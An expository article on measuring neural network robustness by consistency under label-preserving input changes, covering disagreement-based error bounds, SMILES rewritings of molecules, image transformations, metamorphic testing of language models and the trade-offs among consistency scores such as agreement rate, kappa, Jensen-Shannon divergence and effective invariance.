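# Consistency Under Input Augmentation as a Measure of Neural Network Robustness

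## What the measure is and what it can prove

Consistency under input augmentation measures how often a neural network's predictions stay the same when a tester changes its inputs in ways that should not affect the right answer. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a quarter turn, and a reworded question still has the same answer. If the network's prediction changes, at least one of its predictions is wrong. Researchers apply the test to images, language and molecules, usually as evidence that a network is robust, but a network can score perfectly and still be wrong about every input.

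A neural network is a program with many adjustable weights. Training sets the weights from examples, each pairing an input with its correct answer, called the label. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network maps each new input to a prediction, which may be a class such as "dog", a number such as a boiling point, or a piece of text.

### From extra training data to a test

Engineers first used augmentations to enlarge small sets of labelled examples. An augmentation is an altered copy of an example, such as a mirrored, rotated or zoomed photograph, that keeps the original's label. The network trains on the originals and the copies together.

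Chemistry has an unusually clean version of the same technique. SMILES, a notation from the 1980s, represents a molecule as a line of text, with letters for the atoms and most of the hydrogen left out. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has a chain of two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, so a chemist can write it as CCO from one end or OCC from the other. Both strings are correct, and larger molecules have far more valid strings. Databases need one string per molecule, so each program has its own rule for choosing one, called the canonical SMILES.

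Bjerrum (2017), in *SMILES Enumeration as Data Augmentation for Neural Network Modeling of Molecules*, started with 602 training molecules whose strength as inhibitors of an enzyme was known, and generated about 130 strings for each. Bjerrum trained one network on only the canonical strings and another on the whole enlarged set. On 71 held-out molecules, the first reached an R² of 0.56 (a measure of fit where 1 is perfect) and the second reached 0.66. Both figures are probably a little high, because Bjerrum also used the held-out molecules to choose the networks' settings. When Bjerrum gave the first network other valid strings for the same held-out molecules, its R² fell to 0.26.

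That last comparison uses augmentation to test a finished model. Such a test is worth running even on networks trained on augmented data. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, trained an image classifier on pictures with random changes of geometry, contrast and brightness. They then compared the network's internal activity on 10,000 test images with its activity on altered copies. The internal layers were no more stable under the changes than the raw pixels, although the network classified 91.5% of the test images correctly.

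Software engineers had developed the same kind of test for a different reason, which is that they often have to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. In 1998 T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed comparing a program's outputs for related inputs, a method they called metamorphic testing. A typical rule is that paraphrasing a question must not change the answer. Much of the recent work on language models is also called metamorphic testing.

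### Terms that are easy to confuse

A model is invariant to a transformation if its output stays the same when the input is transformed, and equivariant if its output changes in step with the input. A network that predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms should be equivariant to rotation, because the forces turn with the molecule. A network that predicts boiling point should be invariant, because a molecule's boiling point does not depend on its orientation or the notation used to write it.

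Few trained networks are exactly invariant to any transformation, so testers measure consistency, which is how often or how closely a network's predictions match across versions of the same input. The simplest measure, C, is the share of test inputs for which the network makes the same prediction on the original and the transformed copy. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the labels. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) make the same distinction in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*. Their consistency score also accounts for the network's confidence, and it does not use labels.

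Robustness means staying correct when inputs vary in a particular way, such as through rotation, typing errors or a change of camera. A program that answers "cat" to every picture is invariant to every transformation, but it is not robust, because its accuracy is only the share of cats in the test set.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Deng and colleagues tested 150 classifiers on ordinary photographs and on sketches, blurred pictures and artistic renderings of the same kinds of object. A quarter turn is defined exactly, so a tester can apply it to any picture, but most shifts that matter in practice, such as the difference between a photograph of a violin and a drawing of one, have no exact definition.

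### What a disagreement proves

Let f be the network, x an input and y its right answer, and let T be a label-preserving transformation, meaning one that leaves y as it was. If f(x) and f(T(x)) differ, they cannot both equal y, so at least one of them is wrong. Now count over a whole test set. Write e for the error rate on the original inputs and e′ for the error rate on the transformed ones. Every disagreement adds at least one error to the two tallies together, and disagreements make up a share 1 − C of the inputs. Therefore

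e + e′ ≥ 1 − C.

A network with C = 0.80 gives conflicting answers on 20% of the inputs. The tester can conclude, without knowing any of the right answers, that the network's two error rates add up to at least 20% and average at least 10%.

Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, give the inequality for two separately trained networks that receive the same input. The arithmetic is the same if the second network is replaced by the first network applied to T(x). Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, derive a slightly stronger bound for two networks that a learning algorithm produces from independently drawn training sets. With that bound, 20% disagreement between yes-or-no classifiers would imply an average error of at least 11.3%. But the derivation requires the two classifiers to be independent draws, which one network run on two spellings of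 a molecule does not provide, so the tester can only claim an average error of at least 10%.

The same reasoning applies to numerical predictions. If a network gives ethanol a boiling point of 70 °C for one string and 90 °C for another, at least one prediction is off by 10 degrees or more, whatever the true value. Comparing more versions of an input can prove more errors. If ten versions produce one answer five times, a second three times and a third twice, at least five of the ten predictions are wrong, because at most one of the three answers can be right.

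The bound does not determine where the errors lie. With C = 0.80, the network might be right on every original input and wrong on a fifth of the transformed ones. Bjerrum's first network tended toward this pattern, with a fair fit on the canonical strings and a poor one on the rest. A user who supplies only canonical strings could reasonably ignore its inconsistency.

### What agreement leaves open

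For a task with two possible answers the accounting is exact. When the predictions disagree, one is right and one is wrong. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. If B is the share of inputs on which both are wrong, then

e + e′ = (1 − C) + 2B.

Consistency determines the first term but not the second. When C = 1, the first term is zero and the average error equals B, which can be anything from zero to one. In software testing terms, the rule is a necessary condition for correctness. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a violation reveals a fault even when nobody can check the individual outputs, and *Gimitest* (2026) adds that such rules are not sufficient.

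A model that predicts boiling points only by counting atoms can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Every valid string for ethanol, including CCO and OCC, contains two carbons and one oxygen, so the model predicts the same temperature for each. Dimethyl ether, written COC, has the same atoms as ethanol but with the oxygen in the middle of the chain. The model therefore has to predict the same boiling point for both compounds, although they boil at different temperatures.

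Ethanol boils at about 78 °C. *An Equation of State for the Thermodynamic Properties of Dimethyl Ether* (Wu, Zhou and Lemmon, 2011) gives dimethyl ether's normal boiling point as 248.37 K, or −24.8 °C. The gap is about 103 degrees, so a model that predicts the same temperature for both substances must be wrong by more than 50 degrees for at least one of them. Rewriting the input for either substance will never expose this error. To detect it, the tester needs a measured value, or at least needs to know that the two boiling points should differ.

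Madani and colleagues describe the extreme case, a learner that always outputs the same constant and so has no disagreement. They also describe a case that is harder to detect, in which a learner memorises its training data and outputs a constant everywhere else. This learner has low disagreement and low training error but can still fail badly on new inputs.

Ordinary models show the same thing in milder form. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 label-free tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The datasets did have labels, which made it possible to check afterwards what the tests had missed. The rule failed in roughly a fifth of the cases. Even if every failure were genuine, that would prove an average error of only about 10%. According to the labels, the models were wrong on about 37% of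 the original inputs. In 27% of all cases, or about a third of the passes, the rule held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong.

Part of that figure is an artefact, since one of the four tasks often has several acceptable answers and the comparison allowed only one. But on natural language inference, where the model must pick one of three fixed labels, wrong answers that passed still made up 23% of all cases. These models are well behind current ones, so the percentages will have changed. Cho and colleagues suggest that wrong answers pass because a wrong answer to the original input often comes with a similar wrong answer to the altered one, and there is no obvious reason why this would stop happening in newer models.

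Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how many errors contradictions can reveal. They gave pairs of models two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must have made a mistake. A model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is also wrong, but its answers don't contradict each other. Among the false claims that both models in a pair accepted, contradictions in the models' text outputs exposed between 30% and 78%, after correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. The remaining shared errors looked the same as agreement on the truth. This test uses a different rule from "same input, same answer", but it has the same asymmetry as the equation above.

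Disagreement between separately trained networks can estimate their error rate, not just give a lower bound on it. Jiang and Baek trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point or the order of their training data, and found that the rate at which the two disagreed on unlabelled images was close to their actual error rate. They prove that the two rates are equal on average if the whole family of such networks is well calibrated, so that an answer on which 70% of the networks agree is right 70% of the time. This condition applies to many separately trained networks, whereas a single network uses the same weights for both versions of an input, so there is less reason to expect it to make different mistakes on them.

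### Why people want it anyway

A consistency test needs no labels, which are expensive and, for molecules, may each require a laboratory measurement. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a rule has to be defined only once and can then check potentially millions of automatically generated inputs. The article lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used metamorphic testing.

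The test also treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so a customer can run it on a commercial model through the ordinary interface. It works in a new domain before anyone has collected correct answers, which is when a user would most like to know whether to trust the model. It can also catch faults that a labelled test set misses. In about 11% of the cases that Cho and colleagues ran, the model answered the original input correctly but still violated the rule. This often pointed to an error on the altered input, for which the dataset had no label.

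### The steps from agreement to robustness

Inferring that a model is robust because its predictions agree takes four steps, and each can fail independently. First, the transformation has to preserve the right answer. When Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 rule violations by hand, only 62% were real faults, and the most common cause of false alarms was that the altered input had changed in meaning. Second, a high score has to reflect stable predictions rather than, say, a task with so few possible answers that agreement is easy to reach. Third, agreement has to go with correctness. The atom-counting model shows that agreement doesn't logically imply correctness, so researchers have to establish the link by experiment for the kind of model and data in question. Finally, the changes tested have to represent the changes the model will meet in use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of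 Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes test sets as one link in a chain of evidence and points out that two models can behave identically on a test while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut. A network that gives the same answer for a thousand spellings of a molecule could be relying on either, and the difference would first appear on a kind of molecule that nobody had thought to include in the test.

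## Choosing changes that keep the right answer

A disagreement between two predictions proves an error only if the two inputs have the same right answer. The tester has to check this separately, and the difficulty depends on the kind of input. For molecules written as text, a program can usually do the check. For photographs, whether the right answer stays the same depends on what the network has to predict, and in doubtful cases a person has to compare the pictures.

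### Five ways to rewrite a molecule

*Measuring Chemical LLM robustness to molecular representations* (Ganeeva, Khrabrov et al., 2025) uses five ways to rewrite a SMILES string without changing the molecule. Toluene, a common solvent, can illustrate all five. It is a ring of six carbon atoms with a seventh attached. In SMILES, a lower-case `c` stands for a carbon in an aromatic ring, whose atoms share some electrons around the whole ring. A pair of matching digits marks the two atoms that close the ring, and parentheses enclose a side branch.

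| Rewriting | Toluene | What happens to the string |
|---|---|---|
| Canonicalisation | `Cc1ccccc1` | The program substitutes its own standard string |
| Random atom order | `c1ccc(C)cc1` | The string starts at another atom and takes another path |
| Ring renumbering | `Cc7ccccc7` | A different digit closes the ring |
| Explicit hydrogens | `[CH3][c]1[cH][cH][cH][cH][cH]1` | Every atom states how many hydrogens it carries |
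| Kekulisation | `CC1=CC=CC=C1` | Alternating single and double bonds replace the aromatic symbols |

Canonicalisation doesn't change a string that is already canonical, so any deterministic model will show perfect consistency on a test set prepared with the same program. However, programs choose different canonical strings and interpret some SMILES notation differently. According to O'Boyle (2012), nobody had published a formal specification of SMILES, and a community effort to write one began only in 2007. *Where to cut, how deep* (2026) uses these differences as a test by replacing each string with the canonical string from another program, OpenBabel. It keeps a rewritten string only if RDKit, a widely used chemistry toolkit, still reads it as the original molecule.

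Bjerrum shuffled the numbering of a molecule's atoms, had RDKit write a string without its canonical ordering, and repeated this to collect new strings. Bjerrum lists seven strings for toluene. Such counts depend on the software, because random sampling can only return strings that the program can produce. Kimber, Engelke and colleagues (2018) report in *Synergy Effect between Convolutional Neural Networks and the Multiplicity of SMILES* that RDKit's earlier function missed some valid strings because of restrictions in its rules.

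When rings are renumbered, two-digit numbers need a percent sign. `Cc%12ccccc%12` is toluene, but a program would read `Cc12ccccc12` as having two ring bonds, numbered 1 and 2, between the same pair of atoms. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a benchmark of chemical reasoning, draws its new ring numbers at random from 1 to 100. Renumbering doesn't change the strings of molecules without rings, such as ethanol. If 40% of the test molecules have no ring, C cannot fall below 0.40 for a model with repeatable outputs, so the tester should count only the strings that changed.

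When hydrogens are written explicitly, a mistake in the brackets can change the molecule. Methane is `C` or `[CH4]`, but `[C]` is a bare carbon atom, because a bracketed atom without a stated hydrogen count has none. Kekulisation is safer. Software from Daylight, the company that developed the notation, converts the alternating form of benzene to the aromatic form when it reads the string, according to the manual chapter *SMILES*.

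### Small edits that change the molecule

Alanine exists in two mirror-image forms, L and D, and cells use the L form to build proteins. Daylight's *SMILES Tutorial* gives `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` for L-alanine and `N[C@H](C)C(=O)O` for D-alanine. These strings differ by one character, far less than two spellings of toluene do, but they represent different molecules.

A tester cannot detect the change by comparing only the marks. The symbol `@` means that the next three neighbours, viewed from the preceding atom, run anticlockwise in the order the string lists them, and `@@` means they run clockwise. If two neighbours swap places in the string, the mark must therefore also switch for the string to describe the same molecule. `N[C@H](C(=O)O)C` is L-alanine, although it has the same `@` as the D-alanine string above.

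Deleting the chirality mark gives `NC(C)C(=O)O`, which could describe L-alanine, D-alanine or a mixture. The two forms may bind to an enzyme with different strengths, so a model predicting binding strength may have no single right answer for the shortened string. Flipping the mark doesn't change the right answer for melting point, because pure mirror-image forms melt at the same temperature. Rewriting the string without changing the molecule is safe for any property of the molecule, and an edit that does change the molecule may still be safe for a particular task.

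The usual check is to convert both SMILES strings to canonical form with the same program and compare the results. The canonical form has to include the marks that distinguish mirror-image molecules. Daylight's "unique" SMILES omits them, so L-alanine and D-alanine would look identical. Its "absolute" SMILES includes them.

Chemists can reasonably disagree about tautomers, forms of a compound that convert into each other when a hydrogen atom moves. In 2-hydroxypyridine, `Oc1ccccn1`, the hydrogen is on the oxygen, and in 2-pyridone, `O=c1cccc[nH]1`, it is on the nitrogen. A dissolved sample contains both. Protonation raises the same problem. In water, acetic acid, `CC(=O)O`, loses a hydrogen ion to become acetate, `CC(=O)[O-]`, and the proportions depend on the solution's acidity. If the label is a laboratory measurement on a solution, both strings can describe the same sample and so have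 the same right answer, but the answer changes if the label is an energy calculated for one structure. An ordinary canonical comparison would reject these pairs in either case because it treats the two forms as different molecules. A tester who includes them should report them separately from the five rewritings above.

A fixed arrangement of atoms can have more than one accepted description. The Daylight manual accepts both `CN(=O)=O` and `C[N+](=O)[O-]` for nitromethane, as different useful representations of the same substance. A model should predict the same boiling point for both, but the correct count of charged atoms in the string differs between them.

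### Pictures, and what the network has to predict

*Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 50 techniques for altering images into ten families. Geometric changes such as rotation, flipping and shifting move the pixels, and photometric changes alter brightness, contrast or colour. Other families add noise to the image, blur or sharpen it, or crop, erase and shuffle parts of it. Some techniques blend an image with parts of itself or with other images, and some use generative networks to produce a new version. Adversarial techniques make small changes calculated to mislead a network.

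None of these changes preserves the answer for every task. A dog turned by 180 degrees is still a dog, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9. Removing colour does not affect digit reading, but it destroys the information needed to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one. Mirroring a road sign can turn "left" into "right". Cropping is usually safe when the object fills the frame, but it can remove a small object near the edge, in which case the network is correct to stop reporting it.

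The risk also varies between classes within one task. De Silva and colleagues found that colour changes and shifts caused many failures for some kinds of object and few for others. They attribute the difference to some classes depending on colour or texture, and to some objects being small or close to the border. An average over all classes can hide the fact that a transformation is invalid for one of them.

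### Answers that should change with the input

*Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (Huang, Halbe and colleagues, 2021) calls an augmentation invariant if it preserves the label and covariant if the label changes with the input. For a network that names the object in an image, replacing the background is invariant. If the network counts zebras, removing one of two is covariant because the right answer drops from two to one.

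A tester can still use covariant changes if the effect on the answer is known. Let S be the change that the right answer should undergo when T transforms the input. The rule to test is then

f(T(x)) = S(f(x)).

Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Invariance is the special case in which S leaves the answer unchanged. The error bound still applies because the rule must hold whenever f(x) and f(T(x)) are both right, so every violation means that at least one of them is wrong. For example, when T rotates a 6 by 180 degrees, S replaces "6" with "9", so a network that answers "6" both times has made a mistake.

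An object detector names each object it finds and draws a box around it. If a picture is 640 pixels wide and a box runs from 100 to 180 pixels from the left edge, the correct box after a mirror flip runs from 460 to 540. The object's name should stay the same, so a test of the detector needs invariance for the name and equivariance for the box. To test a model that predicts the forces in a molecule, the tester can rotate the molecule, run the model again, rotate the new prediction back by the same angle and measure how far it is from the original prediction.

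If the tester required the forces to stay unchanged when the atoms are rotated, a correct network would fail. A network that predicts zero force on every atom would pass. It would also pass the correct equivariance test, because a zero force is still zero after rotation. An equivariance test, like an invariance test, can therefore pass a network that gives a useless constant answer.

Some questions about molecular strings also require equivariance. The number of rings in toluene does not depend on how the string is written, but the positions of the ring atoms do. They are atoms 2 to 7 in `Cc1ccccc1` and atoms 1 to 6 in `c1ccccc1C`. MolecularIQ includes both counting and indexing tasks, and for the indexing tasks, the tester has to translate positions from one string to the other before comparing answers.

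Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier on upright 6s and 9s together with copies rotated by 180 degrees, and switched the labels of the copies. In one version, they penalised the network for giving different outputs for an image and its rotated copy. Its accuracy on digits rotated by 45 degrees fell as they strengthened the penalty, as one would expect, because the penalty pushed the network towards giving the same output for a 6 and a 9.

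### The bound when some answers change by accident

Suppose now that a transformation is meant to preserve the answer but changes it for a share δ of the inputs. On those inputs the network may disagree with itself and be right both times. Changed answers can explain disagreements on at most a share δ of the inputs, and every other disagreement still proves an error. Therefore

e + e′ ≥ 1 − C − δ,

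where e′ counts errors against the right answers for the transformed inputs. The average of the two error rates is at least (1 − C − δ)/2.

With C = 0.80 and δ = 0.05, the average error is at least (0.20 − 0.05)/2, or 7.5%, compared with at least 10% for a perfect transformation. The correction matters most for good models. With C = 0.96 and the same δ, the bound is negative, so the disagreements don't show that the network made any errors. Changes in the correct answer could account for all of them.

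For the five SMILES rewritings, δ is close to zero as long as the software works correctly, so the tester can use nearly the full bound. For images and language, the tester has to estimate δ by inspection. The tester only needs to inspect the disagreements, because changes to the right answer elsewhere do not weaken the bound. Cho and colleagues checked violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. If that share holds for all their violations, the average error that can be proved from them falls from about 10% to about 6%.

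### How studies check that the answer survived

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) distinguish three properties of an altered picture. The picture is valid if a person can confidently assign it to one of the task's classes, realistic if it looks like something that could exist, and label-preserving if it still belongs to its original class. For example, if a program bends a 6 into a neat 0, the result is valid and realistic but does not preserve the label.

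Riccio and Tonella examined five programs that generate test images, using 220 human assessors and two automated validators. The validators are networks trained to reconstruct the training images, and they reject any image they reconstruct badly. They accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time, but the accepted images did not always keep their labels. These validators cannot detect a changed label, because an image altered into a neat 0 resembles the training data even if it began as another digit. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore used 364 human assessors. Two assessors looked at each image and either picked its class or marked it as invalid, which reveals any changed label.

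Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, needed a similar check for five programs that score how well a caption fits a picture. Turning the pictures upside down raised the scores by about 6 to 8%, although simple captions of the form "There is a dog" remained true. Moving the object from the top left to the bottom right raised the scores by about 7 to 9%. Shifts of this size matter when people use the scores to rank captioning systems. Assuming that flips affect two systems' scores independently, they estimate that vertical flips would reverse the order of systems 0.7% apart about 28% of the time under CLIPScore, one of the five programs.

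Three human raters judged each of 480 pairs of original and altered examples to check that the alterations had not changed the meaning. A majority accepted both versions in 97.3% of the pairs and rated them equally good in 96.6%. Leaving out the pairs in which only one version was acceptable shifted the median score changes by at most 0.3 percentage points. Blurring the pictures changed the scores much less than moving the object did, so loss of detail does not explain the effect of moving it.

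This is good evidence that most of the score changes are faults of the scoring programs. The evidence is less precise for any one transformation. Only 80 of the 480 pairs, for example, were vertical flips. Even if the raters had found no changed answers among those 80, the 95% upper confidence bound on δ would be about 3.7%, which is small compared with a disagreement rate of 20% but not with one of 5%.

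De Silva and colleagues studied systems that retrieve pictures similar to a query picture. Their metamorphic relation requires every picture retrieved for an altered query to belong to the original query's true category. This rule needs category labels, so it measures errors on altered queries more than consistency. A system that retrieves pictures from the same wrong category for both the original and the altered query violates the rule, but would pass a test that only compares the two results. Conversely, *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) notes that an image classifier can be wrong about the original and right about the altered copy, which a consistency test counts as a violation.

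De Silva and colleagues checked the realism of the altered pictures by having LLaVA, a model that accepts images and text, score them on nine criteria, for a total of up to 18 points. Rewording the criteria moved the scores by 2.8 points on average, so the researchers relied on the ranking of the techniques rather than their scores. They also collected human ratings of 900 pictures. LLaVA's average differed from the human average by 1.15 points across the three datasets. This comparison of dataset averages does not establish that LLaVA and the raters objected to the same pictures.

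Realism is also an indirect test of whether a change preserves the label, as the bent 6 shows. Simulated weather was among the best techniques for producing realistic images that caused many failures. But on one dataset it changed the images so much that, as De Silva and colleagues acknowledge, retrieving a different result may be correct. They advise treating the failure figures for such strong changes as upper bounds.

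### How strong a change, and who decides

A very weak transformation, such as a rotation of half a degree, preserves the right answer but tests almost nothing, because most classifiers will give the same prediction. Larger rotations expose more errors but also change the right answer for more inputs, so a consistency score means little unless the tester states the strength. De Silva and colleagues tried each technique at only one strength and warn that milder or stronger settings could change their ranking.

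*Models of Computational Profiles* (2021) limits each setting, such as the angle of rotation, to a range within which a person would still see the same content. The limits are partly a matter of judgement. Huang and colleagues treat a 6 as a 6 when rotated by up to 60 degrees and as a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees, but a 6 lying on its side has no obvious right answer.

SMILES strings largely avoid this trade-off. *Where to cut, how deep* measures the strength of a rewriting as the share of the string's tokens (the pieces into which a language model divides text) that it changes. Switching to OpenBabel's canonical string changes the smallest share and writing out the hydrogens the largest, but neither changes the molecule. A tester can therefore make the rewriting as drastic as the notation allows without raising δ.

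For images, whether a change preserves meaning depends partly on who judges it. Agarwal and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving when raters find the caption equally acceptable before and after it. By that standard, calling the bed in a photograph "cheap" or "expensive" preserves the meaning, because the photograph does not show the price, although the two captions contradict each other. A scoring program could reasonably penalize both adjectives as unsupported. Agarwal and colleagues object to the unequal effect on CLIPScore, which rose by about 2% for "cheap" and fell by about 6% for "expensive".

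Riccio and Tonella's definition of a valid input refers to experts in the subject, but they recruited their assessors through a crowdsourcing platform. Almost anyone can tell whether a distorted 6 is still a 6, but a radiologist is needed to judge whether a blurred X-ray still shows a hairline fracture. For X-rays, a δ estimated from untrained raters could be badly wrong.

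## Turning predictions into a consistency score

The formula used to turn a network's predictions on the augmented copies into a score can determine which of two networks looks more stable. Counting matching answers leaves out the network's confidence. Comparing probabilities includes it, but can give a nearly perfect score even when the answer changes.

### Counting matching answers

The agreement rate C compares each original with one copy. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is used directly in the error bound. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) reports 1 − C, the probability that the top prediction changes.

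With several copies of each input, the tester can compare every pair of versions. If n_j of the n versions receive answer j, the pairwise agreement is

Σ n_j(n_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the answers. Take ten versions of a molecule that receive one answer five times, a second three times and a third twice. The score is 28/90, or 0.31. If the tester compares only the original with its nine copies, the score is 4/9, 2/9 or 1/9, depending on which answer the original received. That comparison makes sense when users mostly submit one version, such as the canonical SMILES string. Otherwise the original has no special claim to be right, and the pairwise score is the better summary.

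Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, use the majority share instead. They make ten copies of each input, find the class that the network predicts most often, and record the share of copies that receive it:

μ = max_j (n_j / n).

The ten versions above have a majority share of 0.5. In general, at least a fraction 1 − μ of the predictions for an input must be wrong. With K classes the score cannot fall below 1/K, so 0.5 is the worst possible score for a yes-or-no task and a poor one for a task with 1,000 classes. The score is also the same for a 5–5 split and a 5–3–2 split, although the pairwise agreement is 0.44 for the first and 0.31 for the second. Ng and colleagues tried an entropy formula that does distinguish such splits, but it performed about the same or slightly worse in their experiments. The majority share also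 leaves out the prediction for the original input, so a network that predicts "dog" for the original and "cat" for all ten copies gets a perfect score of 1.

### Agreement by chance

Suppose two programs ignore their input and each answers "no" at random 90% of the time. Both answer "no" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both answer "yes" in 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. A network with C = 0.85 on a task with the same mix of answers is therefore only slightly more consistent than these programs.

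In general, if the network gives answer j to a share p_j of the originals and p′_j of the copies, the agreement expected by chance is

C₀ = Σ p_j p′_j.

Chance-adjusted consistency is C − C₀, which is 0.03 for the network above. A network with the same C on ten equally common classes has C₀ = 0.10 and an adjusted score of 0.75. The maximum of C − C₀ varies with the task, so statisticians often divide the difference by 1 − C₀ to get Cohen's kappa, which is 0.17 for the first network and 0.83 for the second.

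The tester has to decide what counts as chance. If the baseline is uniform guessing among K classes, a model that always answers "cat" still gets a high score. If the baseline uses the model's own answer frequencies, then C₀ = 1 and the adjusted score is correctly zero. *PARC* (2025), a framework for testing models that take both images and text, scales its consistency score so that random guessing gives zero. Swapping the image or negating the question with an antonym brought the tested models' scores close to zero.

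The adjustment works poorly when one class is rare. A good screening network might correctly answer "no" for 99% of patients. Its C₀ is about 0.98, so even perfect agreement gives an adjusted score of only 0.02, and a few flips change kappa greatly. The tester should always report C alongside the adjusted score, because the error bound holds only for raw disagreements.

### Comparing probabilities

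Most classifiers output a probability for every class. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is the network's confidence. A score that compares the two full lists of probabilities, p for the original and q for the augmented copy, can detect changes even when the predicted class stays the same.

The usual choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It averages the two lists into m = (p + q)/2 and then measures how far each one lies from the average:

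JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p_j ln(p_j / m_j).

Identical lists give 0, and lists with no class in common give the maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69). The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence can also be used alone as a distance, but KL(p‖q) generally differs from KL(q‖p). KL(p‖q) also becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability under p.

*Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) lists other distances that researchers use when training networks to be consistent, including the L1 and L2 distances. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities and ranges from 0 to 2. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences and ranges from 0 to √2.

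Wang and colleagues' own invariance measure compares the network's outputs over a whole data set under one transformation with its outputs under another, and takes the largest distance between the outputs for any two transformations. A comparison of whole data sets can miss errors on individual inputs. If a test set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and rotation makes a network classify every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, the overall distribution of outputs doesn't change. Wang and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the output for a transformed input is closer to the output for the original input than to the output for any other input. Under that assumption, their data-set distance equals the sum of the L1 distances between individual pairs.

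Deng and colleagues object that distances between probability lists overlook the predicted class. They propose effective invariance, or EI. If p̂ and p̂′ are the network's confidences on the original and the copy, then

EI = √(p̂ · p̂′) if the predicted classes match, and EI = 0 if they differ.

If the network predicts the same class with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, agreement is 1 and EI is √0.36, or 0.6. The table shows three more pairs of outputs for a three-class task.

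| Original | Copy | Agreement | EI | L1 | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.148 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.34, 0.36, 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.0003 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.70 | 0.463 |

In the third row the predicted class changes, yet JS is about 500 times smaller than in the first row, where the class stays the same. Deng and colleagues give a similar example, with a JS of 0.076 for confident predictions that match and 0.029 for unsure predictions that don't. The problem is worst on difficult images, where networks tend to spread probability across many classes, which makes any two outputs look alike.

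### Whether confidence belongs in the score

EI gives the second row of the table, where nothing changes, a lower score than the first, where the network's confidence drops by more than half. This looks backwards for a measure of stability. EI also rewards overconfidence. A network computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, and multiplying all the logits by the same number greater than one makes the network more confident without changing any predicted class. In a two-class task, multiplying them by five raises a confidence of 0.60 to 0.88. If a network had perfect agreement and a confidence of 0.60 throughout, its EI would also rise from 0.60 to 0.88.

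Deng and colleagues argue that a model deserves a high invariance score only if it is highly confident in predicting the same class, so EI penalizes a match when either prediction has low confidence. This has some merit, because a match could easily have been a mismatch if the top classes were nearly tied. They also found that confidence alone tracked accuracy poorly, so the agreement part of EI contributes. But their comparison covers publicly available networks that nobody had tuned to score well on EI, so it does not rule out that a developer could raise the score by scaling up the logits.

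Ng and colleagues note that a network's output probabilities can become poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data, so they use only its predicted classes.

The *Supplementary Document for On the Strong Correlation Between Model Generalization and Invariance* describes two alternatives to EI. One scores a match as 1 − |p̂ − p̂′|, which is high when the two confidences are close, whatever their level. It gives 0.5 for the first row of the table and 1 for the second. The other keeps EI for matches but scores mismatches as minus the JS divergence instead of zero, so that a confident flip lowers the score more than a near-tie. This version tracked accuracy better than plain EI on photographs similar to the training data, but much worse on sketches.

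Averaged over a test set, EI equals C multiplied by the average of √(p̂ · p̂′) among the matches. An EI of 0.60 could come from a network that always agrees with itself at a confidence of 0.60, or from one that agrees 63% of the time at a confidence of 0.95. The second network's disagreements imply an average error rate of at least 18%, but the first network has no disagreements from which to infer any errors. Reports of EI should therefore include C.

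### Numerical predictions

Predicted temperatures or binding strengths almost never match exactly, so the tester has to measure their spread. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the predictions for one input divided by the absolute value of their mean. It is zero for identical predictions and has no fixed upper limit.

The coefficient of variation only makes sense for positive quantities with a true zero, such as concentrations or temperatures in kelvins. If a network predicts boiling points of 70 °C and 90 °C for two spellings of ethanol, the mean is 80, the standard deviation is 14.1 and the coefficient of variation is 0.18. In kelvins the same two predictions give 0.04. Butane boils at about −0.5 °C, and predictions of −5.5 °C and 4.5 °C for it are closer together, but their coefficient of variation is about 14 because the mean is almost zero. For logarithms, or energies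 measured from an arbitrary reference point, the tester should report the standard deviation in the original units.

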